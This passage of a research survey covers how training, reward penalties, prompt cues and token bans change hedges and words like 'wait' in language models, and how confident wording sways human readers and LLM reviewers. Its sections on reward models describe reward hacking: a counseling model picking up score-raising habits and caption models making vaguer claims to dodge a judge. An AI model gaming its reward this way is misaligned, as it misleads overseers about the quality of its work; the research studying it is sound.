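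Pandey and colleagues report that their hedging and checking words do transfer between datasets, although they build a separate list for each model. This is compatible with the other results, because ranking traces requires less stability than applying a fixed threshold. If every trace on a harder test contains twice as many hedges, their order stays the same and the ranking works as well as before. But a rule that flags any trace with more than five hedges would now flag every trace that would previously have had three.

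## How training changes the words

Training can make a model write "wait" or "perhaps" far more often or almost never. A model may copy the words from the text it trains on. Reinforcement learning may make them more or less common even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Developers may also lower the reward for using certain words. Accuracy often rises during the same training, but usually for reasons that have little to do with the words.

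### Copying "wait" from training text

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, "wait" and similar words became several times more common. This led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its steps. *Inherited, Not Invented* traces "wait" through the training histories of open-weight models to test whether reinforcement learning creates it.

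The researchers examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait" (less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens). Median accuracy gains on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below that rate in 17 of the runs. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it in the researchers' own runs, where "however" made up almost all of the sentence openers they tracked.

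The exception was General-Reasoner, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens after training, mostly to correct itself. The researchers suspect that its base model had already learned the word in pretraining. A larger base model from the same family, trained with the same recipe, used the word at a rate below the threshold.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, usually led models to write "wait". Of 14 models that were trained to imitate traces and whose base models didn't use the word, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tended to open its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Models seem to pick up whichever words their traces contain, so a hedge counter may partly measure whose traces a developer used.

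In the released copies of OLMo-3, "wait" was rare throughout pretraining and became about 100 times as common in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data that included reasoning traces. This links the increase to a stage of training, but not to particular examples.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the rate of "wait" before and after several kinds of training:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
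|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 90.0% → 91.0% | 3.86 → 4.52 |

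The first two models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, and ended up about equally accurate. One almost never writes "wait" and the other writes it about three times per 1,000 tokens. A detector that counts the word as a sign of either trouble or care would score them very differently.

Their starting accuracies differ because the researchers used a different prompt format for each, and the base model did badly with the first one. Some of the 42.9-point median gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format rather than from getting better at mathematics. This doesn't affect the finding about "wait", since the finished models solved most of the problems without using the word.

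A model can pick up the word "wait" from very little text. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct traces in which sentences began with "Wait,". After 64 of these traces, the model wrote "wait" 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens. After 512, the rate was 7.52, higher than for most of the released reasoning models.

### Rewards that change a word indirectly

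A reward that depends only on the final answer can still change how often a model uses a word. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right 8 times. Right attempts earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and training compares each reward with the average of 0.5. It then makes every word in the right attempts slightly more likely and every word in the wrong ones slightly less likely. If "wait" appears in two of the right attempts and six of the wrong ones, it will tend to become rarer, whether or not it contributed to the mistakes.

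Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a word the model never writes, which would explain why "wait" stayed absent in 17 of the 18 runs. If the model already uses a word, training can make it more or less frequent.

During the training of OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the model's use of "wait" rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens, then fell to 12.4 by the end. The increase was largest on easy problems. Before training, the model wrote "wait" at similar rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems (4.62), and on the 2024 problems from AIME, a much harder competition (5.03). After training, the rates were 17.10 on GSM8K and 7.37 on AIME. Someone who took frequent "wait"s as a sign of a hard problem would now conclude that GSM8K is harder than AIME.

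The way the model wrote "wait" also changed. At the start, 88.9% of occurrences had a capital letter and a comma ("Wait,"), but by the end only 37.5% did, because the model increasingly dropped the comma. A program that searched for exactly "Wait," would have found about 4.4 uses per 1,000 tokens at the start and 4.7 at the end, missing nearly all of the roughly 150% increase in the word's use.

Whether reinforcement learning makes a model write "wait" more or less often also depends on the training recipe. When the researchers trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own recipe, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value after 400 steps. In the released run, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value by the same point.

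The clearest case of a word disappearing is in the model that learned "Wait," from 512 traces. Over 400 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, its use of the word fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to none in more than three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The researchers had predicted that the word would become more common. They measured its frequency only before this training and at step 400, so it may have disappeared much sooner.

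Length is an alternative explanation. Responses could be at most 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses reached that limit and earned no reward. Training therefore favored shorter responses, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767. If "wait" appeared mainly in long, rambling responses, it could have disappeared with them even if the word itself did no harm.

The researchers tested this by raising the limit to 8,192 tokens and counting the word only in responses that finished. Its rate still fell from 7.45 uses per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01. About a fifth of responses still reached the higher limit, so some pressure to be brief remained, but that pressure is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

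Another control used the same 512 traces with "Next," in place of "Wait,". These are the results under the longer limit:

| Opening word in the traces | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait," | 43.9% | 68.2% |
| "Next," | 40.2% | 66.6% |

The model that learned "Next," gained about as much accuracy as the one that learned and then lost "Wait,", so losing "wait" can't be the main reason for the improvement. In the runs with the shorter limit, reinforcement learning also reduced the learned "Next," to 12% of its starting rate, so it seems to weaken such habits generally. It removed "wait" far more thoroughly, and the experiment doesn't show why.

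### Whether reward models favor hedges

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use a reward model, a separate program trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives each new response a score that predicts how much people would like it. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that contain certain words, the language model can learn to use them.

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models scored hedged text below plain text. Training on such scores would teach a model to sound confident regardless of how often it was right.

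A more recent study suggests that training can instead encourage hedging. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on the judgments of clinical psychologists. During training, they used another language model to look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It listed 20 over 200 training steps, and two of them were forms of hedging.

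One, listed at step 87, was to put a disclaimer before an observation, such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark". The other, at step 112, was to soften questions with phrases like "if you're up for it". Both phrases seem meant mainly as courtesy, one of the purposes Hyland found for hedges in scientific papers. A counselor may have good reason to be courteous, and psychologists may have preferred such replies for that reason.

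This evidence is indirect because it comes from the habits that spread during training, not from scoring the same reply with and without its hedge. It also concerns one reward model in one field. But because of it, we can't safely assume that current reward models punish hedging.

A reward can also encourage hedging when nobody likes hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write long image captions, in which a judge model compares each caption with a reference and checks the differences against the image. "A red or orange awning" is harder to mark wrong than "a red awning", so if the reward only counts explicit errors, a model can improve its score by making vaguer claims. It can also leave details out. In the study, when a judge gave each caption a single overall score, the captions became shorter and contained fewer false claims, but omitted more of what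 was in the image.

### Penalties on a list of words

Some developers discourage particular words directly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, wanted to shorten reasoning traces, which they thought contained too many loops of "wait" and "hmm". Their reward for a response is:

Reward = C × (1 − a × W − b × L)

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. W is between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of reflection words relative to the average in right responses. L is the same measure for response length. The weight a is 0.05 for a response with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. The weight b is 0.20 minus a.

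Suppose right responses contain 60 reflection words on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A right response of average length scores 0.91 if it has 40 of these words and 0.88 if it has 80. Any wrong response scores 0 and any right one scores more than 0.8, so the penalty never makes a wrong response score higher than a right one. Among right responses, however, it favors those with fewer reflection words.

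Yu and colleagues tried the penalties separately and together on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives average changes over five mathematics tests, compared with the original model:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| Words and length | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Words only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

Penalizing the words didn't reduce accuracy, so much of the reflection that disappeared was probably unnecessary. But the accuracy gain may not come from cutting reflection. None of these runs rewarded accuracy alone, so the gain could come from training on 40,000 mathematics problems. The original model's responses to AIME problems also averaged about 12,000 tokens, with a limit of about 16,000. Some of them probably hit the limit before reaching an answer, so shorter responses could raise accuracy even if the reasoning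 were no better.

The software company JetBrains used a similar penalty for a different purpose. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model with two versions, one that writes a reasoning trace before its answer and one that is supposed to answer directly. In an early reinforcement learning run, the direct version began to reason inside its answers, with sentences like "Wait, perhaps I missed a case."

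The developers responded by reducing the reward for right answers that contained words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", with three levels of penalty depending on how many there were. These are the counts in mathematics responses near the end of training. The last column is the length implied by dividing one count by the other:

| | Listed words per response | Listed words per 1,000 characters | Implied length in characters |
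|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.3 | 0.75 | about 9,700 |
| With the penalty | 0.6 | 0.21 | about 2,900 |

The number of listed words per response fell by a factor of 12, but their density fell by a factor of only 3.6. The rest of the drop occurred because responses were less than a third as long with the penalty. Results would therefore change much more for a detector that flags any response containing a listed word than for one that measures density.

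The shorter responses also suggest the model did more than delete the listed words. Removing about seven short words would save a few dozen characters, not 6,800. Most of the missing text was probably the extra checking that these words had introduced. Some of that checking may have been useful, but Kojic and colleagues compare the two runs' word counts, not their accuracy.

The developers designed the penalty not to apply to the version that writes reasoning traces. Two models with the same name and base can use "wait" at very different rates because their developers intended it.

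*ClaimDiff-RL* applies a penalty to hedges instead of reflection markers. It counts phrases like "possibly" and "might be", as well as alternatives of the form "A or B", and allows a certain number of them for free, depending on the length of the caption. Any further ones reduce the reward:

New reward = old reward × e^(−c × number of phrases over the quota)

The constant c sets how harsh the penalty is. If c were 0.1 and the quota two, a caption with five hedges would be three over the quota and keep 74% of its reward.

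The phrase counter doesn't take the image into account, so a caption that may need five hedges because the photograph is blurred would be penalized as much as an evasive caption with five hedges for a clear one. The method's judge partly corrects for this, because it is instructed to treat a hedge as an error only when the image supports a definite claim. The researchers also warn that a model could learn to hedge in ways the phrase counter misses.

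### Penalties that have to keep up with new habits

A fixed list can become outdated during training, so Baldo and colleagues let their list of penalties grow. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores, and can describe one new habit that seems to raise the score while making the replies worse. A smaller model then checks every reply for all the habits on the list. Each habit it finds reduces the reward by 0.5, a large penalty given that the average reward-model score late in training was about 1.

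Without these penalties, the counseling model developed habits that had little to do with good counseling, such as beginning replies with "Okay", which rose from almost none to about 60% of replies. The reward model's scores kept rising, but ratings on MindEval, a separate test of simulated counseling conversations scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 then fell to 3.37. With the penalties, the final rating was 3.80. The ratings came from the same language model that proposed the penalties, although two models from other companies also judged the version trained with them better.

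The less common habits disappeared within a few steps of being listed, and the system then dropped their penalties. The most common ones became much rarer but persisted until the end. New habits kept appearing, and the system added the last one to the list at step 187 of 200.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to its training data. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and the other had at least one. A new counseling model trained with the corrected reward model developed mostly different habits, and its MindEval ratings again rose and then fell. A word list that describes one model's bad habits may therefore miss those of its successor, even if the developers have changed little else.

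Habits can also spread to text that the reward model never reads. When the researchers trained a model to write stories, they rewarded only the finished story. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum where the writing prompts came from still rose from 1% to 59%. Rewards that apply only to answers can therefore affect a detector that reads traces.

### Whether the doubt disappears with the word

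A model that stops writing "perhaps" may have become more certain, or it may be just as uncertain as before without showing it. Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime. It answers "not prime" in six out of ten attempts, and usually adds "perhaps". After training, it never writes "perhaps". If it now answers "not prime" every time, its internal confidence has risen too. If it still gives that answer only six times out of ten, it is as uncertain as before, but the reader no longer sees a warning.

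To tell whether training removes a model's doubt or only the words that express it, researchers would have to measure the model's internal confidence before and after training. The penalty studies measured other things, such as word counts, length and accuracy, so they show only that training can remove the words. Higher accuracy doesn't settle the question, because a model can get more questions right and still be unsure about those it gets wrong.

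In the study of confidence in multilingual models, instruction tuning improved the calibration of expressed confidence on multiple-choice questions but not the calibration of token probabilities, so the two do not always improve together.

The 512 traces that taught the model to write "Wait," were correct, and the researchers could swap "Wait," for "Next," without changing the rest of the text. The word may never have expressed doubt in that model. If it didn't, its disappearance isn't evidence of what happens to real doubt. A word might last longer if reinforcement learning strengthens it because it often introduces a useful check.

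*Inherited, Not Invented* suggests that as OLMo-3 RL-Zero wrote "wait" more often during reinforcement learning, it also did more real revision. A panel of annotators labeled 60 of the model's sentences, some from before reinforcement learning and some from late in it, without knowing which were which. After weighting the sample to represent all sentences, the researchers estimated that the share that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, though the later figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 36.0%).

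Two language models labeled the same sentences. The share labeled as revisions rose from 1.5% to 12.9% with one model, close to the human result. It fell from 26.0% to 12.9% with the other, which labeled many of the early sentences as revisions when the annotators had labeled almost none. An automated judge can therefore get the direction of a change wrong even when its labels for individual sentences agree fairly well with the panel's.

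Even carefully labeling where a model revises its work doesn't measure doubt, because a model can recheck a step it is sure of or carry on while unsure. The test with planted errors shows whether mistakes still prompt a model to write "wait", but only if the model still uses the word. If it no longer does, researchers would need to check whether it still corrects planted errors, either in other words or without announcing the correction.

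## How instructions, banned words and rewriting change the words

A model's wording can also change between requests without further training. In the MRI study, telling the models which scanner to assume justified less hedging, but other changes to a prompt don't.

### Cues and requests in the prompt

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, put short remarks before a question and recorded how confident models said they were, as a number from 0 to 10, not in hedges. Some remarks told the model that its last answer was full of mistakes, some praised it, and some were irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy"). They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared each model's stated confidence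 with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer.

| Text before the question | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Stated confidence rose slightly after every kind of remark, even criticism. It also became a poorer guide to the models' token probabilities, as the already weak correlation between the two fell by a third to a half. Irrelevant text raised confidence about as much as criticism did, so the remark's attitude can't fully explain the rise. Asking the models to match their stated confidence to their token probabilities had no clear effect.

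The results for these remarks don't include accuracy, so we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers stopped asking for a confidence rating, but that was a separate test. The three models appear to be base models without instruction tuning, and chat models might react differently.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025) also measured confidence as a number in an earlier study, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mostly using the older models Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% with changes to the prompt such as synonyms and typos. Their programs searched for changes that reduced confidence, so ordinary rewording would probably lower it less. Many of the changes also altered the model's answer.

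A user can also ask a model to avoid particular words. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The model still used these words, but less often. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions not to mention a concept removed the words for it, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it.

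Asking a model to avoid a word can make it use the word more. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) asked two small reasoning models to avoid 35 listed words. On one test, "wait" became more common than without the request, possibly because the request itself contained the word.

### Blocking a word while the model writes

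Blocking a word is more reliable, because it acts on the step in which the model picks each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

Probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose after "7 times 13 is 91." a model would write "Wait" with a probability of 50%, "So" with 30% and "Therefore" with 20%. With "Wait" blocked, "So" rises to 60% and "Therefore" to 40%. The model then continues from the word it generated, so blocking one word can change all the text that follows.

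When a word consists of several tokens, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng block only the last one, and only when the earlier ones have just appeared, so the model can still use the same tokens in other words.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked 17 words. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any". Their program looked for every token that contained a listed word, and they then removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". The table shows results for three text models on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and two vision models on EMMA-mini, a visual reasoning test:

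| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.8% → 27.5% | 5,734 → 2,269 |
| QvQ-72B-Preview | EMMA-mini | 32.0% → 28.0% | 2,097 → 1,554 |

The text models wrote 14% to 31% less, with no clear change in accuracy. A small change could easily go unnoticed, because the AIME has only 30 problems, and a 2-point difference over five runs is three attempts out of 150. The vision models lost 4 and 7 points on EMMA-mini, but less than 3 points on each of three other visual tests.

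Banning the words lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by more than 12 points in smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating other models' traces. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models depend on the structure of the traces they copied. Size could also be part of the reason, since the Qwen3 model that was less affected by the ban is larger.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, blocked eight words in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests barely changed (43.9% to 44.0%), while its responses shrank from 6,105 tokens to 4,234. However, responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, which favors anything that shortens them, so the ban might have reduced accuracy under a higher limit. The share of failures that the researchers blamed on excessive reflection or on hitting the limit fell from 86% to 37%. Since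 accuracy hardly changed, other kinds of failure must have become more common.

The 2026 results are mixed too. When Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng blocked their 35 words instead of asking the models to avoid them, first-attempt accuracy rose in five of eight combinations of model and test. It fell in the other three, all on mathematics tests, and the largest drop was from 15.1% to 10.1%. Their limit on response length was even tighter, at 4,096 tokens. Without the ban, the smaller model scored 7.7% on an exam with up to ten options per question, which is worse than guessing. Many of its responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer, so some of the gains may come only from shorter responses. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, warns that blocking all reflection words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy.

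A narrower ban blocks "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the word tended to have a lower probability before reflections that confirmed earlier text than before other reflections. Blocking only the low-probability uses shortened responses by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with nearly the same accuracy.

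Using "wait" once can also make a model more likely to use it again. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, the probability of another rose about 100-fold over the next 20 tokens. Ten occurrences in a trace therefore need not reflect ten separate doubts.

### What follows if accuracy holds

If a model does just as well on a test without using "wait", a trace that lacks the word may be as carefully reasoned as one full of it.

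A model can check its work in other words, so it doesn't follow that checking is useless. With the 35 words blocked, one model wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its solution. On grade-school mathematics, nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that had contained checking still did under the ban, according to a judge model. When the researchers only asked the model to avoid the words, many of those responses no longer contained any checking. On another test, asking also left more of the words in the responses than blocking did.

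The word "wait" can still be a sign of an error even if the model would have corrected the error without writing it. In the test with planted errors, "wait" was much more common after a wrong step than after a correct one.

A drop in accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because banning words like "but" and "any" forces a model into sentences it would rarely write. That could cause mistakes even if the word "wait" had no effect on accuracy.

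### One flawed argument in three wordings

Someone can also change the words after the model has finished, by editing the text or asking another model to rewrite it. Take an argument that begins, "The shop raised the price by 20% and later cut it by 20%." Here are three ways to continue it, with the net stance of the whole argument (boosters minus hedges per 100 words, using van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word list):

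| Wording | Rest of the argument | Net stance |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "The two changes appear to be the same size, so they probably cancel out. The price is likely back where it started." | −8.6 |
| Neutral | "The two changes are the same size, so they cancel out. The price is back where it started." | 0 |
| Assured | "The two changes are clearly the same size, so they obviously cancel out. The price is definitely back where it started." | +8.8 |

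All three versions contain the same mistake at the same step. The cut applies to the higher price, so an item that cost $100 goes up to $120 and then down to $96. A detector that flags hedges catches only the first version, one that flags boosters catches only the last, and neither catches the neutral one.

The hedged version is less misleading about how certain its conclusion is, but it isn't better reasoned, because the two percentages rule that conclusion out.

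In other arguments, a hedge does repair the reasoning. "Accidents fell after the council installed a camera, so the camera caused the fall" goes beyond the evidence, since something else may have changed that year. Changing "caused" to "may have caused" fixes this, and a rewrite that deleted "may" would make the argument bad again. A rewrite that matched hedges to a measurement of the model's confidence could make them more informative. A count of hedges changes by the same amount whether an edit affects the reasoning or only the tone.

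In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, hedges such as "may" were 13% rarer in engineering abstracts than the earlier trend predicted, and boosters such as "clearly" were 20% more common. The boosters include "significantly", which often just reports a statistical test. The study doesn't show that AI caused the shift or that the arguments changed. But a threshold for hedges or boosters fitted to older abstracts would now flag a different share of papers, even if researchers reason as they did before.

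### The decline of "delve"

Writers also drop words that get a bad reputation. In early 2024, researchers publicly named "delve", "intricate" and several other words as signs of AI writing. Geng and Trotta tracked such words in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve" peaked between January and March 2024, and the best-known words began to decline in April, within weeks of the publicity. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors but got less attention, kept rising.

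The decline could mean that authors were editing the words out, or that newer models had stopped producing them. Geng and Trotta favor the first explanation because the drop began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That argument applies only to the start of the decline, and newer models may have contributed later.

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the full texts of papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction, where words typical of AI spiked around 2024 and then faded. The papers also became harder to read, but that trend began before their authors could have used AI writing tools.

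Many other words on such lists are still common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) examined 80 of them in articles from the publisher MDPI, and most were much more common in 2025 than in 2021. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025. Some of these words may have peaked between those years and already been in decline by 2025. In Cokyasar's engineering abstracts, words from a list of 31 still appeared about twice as often in 2025 as expected from the earlier trend.

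New words also replace the old ones. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models such as GPT-5 favor "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and these words have been clearly more common than expected in real titles only since 2025. A reader who distrusts any paper containing "delve" will increasingly miss text from newer models and from authors who know to remove the word, although the arguments in that text may be no better.

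## How confident wording affects readers and automated judges

Human readers and language models acting as judges can read an argument instead of counting its hedges, and can catch errors that no word list could find. But their verdicts depend partly on wording, even when the argument stays the same.

### Whether readers notice errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied tone and errors separately. Each of 800 people read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured social situation. Some explanations were sound, and the others each contained one planted error: an omission of a step the conclusion needed, a contradiction that reversed one of the explanation's own claims, or a hallucinated detail that was not in the picture or the text.

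The researchers also randomly assigned each explanation a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral tone or a confident one ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they trusted the system.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
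| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but the differences in agreement and trust could easily be due to chance. Asking people only how much they trusted the system would not have revealed the effect.

These percentages combine sound and flawed explanations. Participants reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with a hallucination. When the tone was confident, participants may have missed more real errors, made fewer false reports, or both. Park and colleagues found that tone had the largest effect for omissions, which suggests that participants did miss some real errors.

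The conclusion mattered more than the tone. When the model's moral judgment differed from the source dataset's, participants reported an error in 27% of sound explanations, compared with 4% when the two matched. For explanations containing contradictions, they reported an error in 82% when the judgments differed and 55% when they matched. People seem to have treated a conclusion they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning.

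Readers' impressions can also differ from a formal assessment of the same arguments. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 13 students and nine systems built on older language models debated British politics. Readers who compared excerpts ranked all nine systems above every student for persuasiveness. The systems did much worse when a program decided the winners by formal debate rules. But a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own, so the rules may have rewarded stubbornness as well as good argument. The readers also often disagreed with each other.

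### Confident answers in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how much people rely on an answer's wording. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later.

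The first row of the table shows how often participants used answers with strong wording, such as "It is definitely". The other rows come from a separate test and show how often two models' strongly worded answers to multiple-choice exam questions were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants used the answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
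| Llama 3.1 8B was wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |

On average, participants used 65.4% of the strongly worded answers. The researchers multiply rates like this by the error rate to estimate how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer. They get about 7% for GPT-4o in English and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the usage and error rates come from different questions.

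The title's claim that people "overrely" fits Llama 3.1 8B better than GPT-4o. Someone who uses two thirds of GPT-4o's confident answers in English, when almost nine in ten are right, is arguably too cautious. Using the same share of Llama's confident answers in German would be a serious mistake, because about three quarters of them were wrong. Both models are old, but newer ones can still differ in how often they are right when they write "definitely", and readers can't tell from the word how reliable the model is.

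Hedges also protected readers less in some languages than in others. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence expressions were weak. But participants were more willing to use a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges did not make them safer. People may discount a hedge that is customary in their language, just as they assign different odds to the word "likely".

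Removing words that signal confidence might not make readers more careful. Rathi and colleagues point out that people tend to rely on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Whether hedges help people catch mistakes

A hedge can help readers if it appears in the right place. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged an AI's moves in a recorded puzzle game, where the AI had to find the piece that its human partner described. Most participants could not see which piece it had picked. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell wrong moves from right ones (an AUROC of 0.50).

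The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. Participants now accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The descriptions helped, but the hedges seem to have helped more.

The researchers had to know which moves were wrong in order to place these hedges. In another version, they placed the hedges using the AI's own uncertainty, which barely separated wrong moves from right ones (AUROC of about 0.55). Participants still deferred to the hedges, but their decisions did not improve because the uncertainty signal was so weak.

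Everyday conversations suggest a weaker effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. Uncertain wording from the chatbot tended to precede both requests for support ("Are you sure?") and objections, with a slightly stronger link to requests. A hard question could cause both the hedge and the user's doubt, so the link doesn't show that hedges make people check. The study also used word lists to find hedges, so it shares the problems of that method.

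### Papers rewritten with more hedges

Researchers increasingly use language models to help review scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording affects these reviews. They took 504 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each, and told it to leave the claims, results and evidence unchanged. In one example, "flips clearly favor" became "flips tend to favor". Six other models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

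All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by ratios ranging from 1.3 to 1 up to 7.0 to 1. Average scores differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest ratio. It would have accepted the confident version but rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%. It also agreed best with human reviewers among the three models that the researchers compared with them. A judge can therefore match human scores well on ordinary papers and still be sensitive to wording.

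All six models gave the confident versions higher scores for evidence and soundness as well as significance. A hedged version might deserve a lower score for significance, because a hedge can weaken a claim. But a weaker claim needs less evidence to support it, so its score for evidence should stay the same or rise.

The two versions differed in both hedges and boosters, so the researchers also changed each separately. A program added or removed words using word lists and simple rules, and three of the models reviewed the edited versions. Each cell shows the percentage of papers whose score rose, then the percentage whose score fell.

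| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered scores for all three models. Removing boosters had a clear effect only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to hedged text lowered scores. An author therefore couldn't rely on adding words like "clearly" to get a better review, but would usually do better with fewer hedges.

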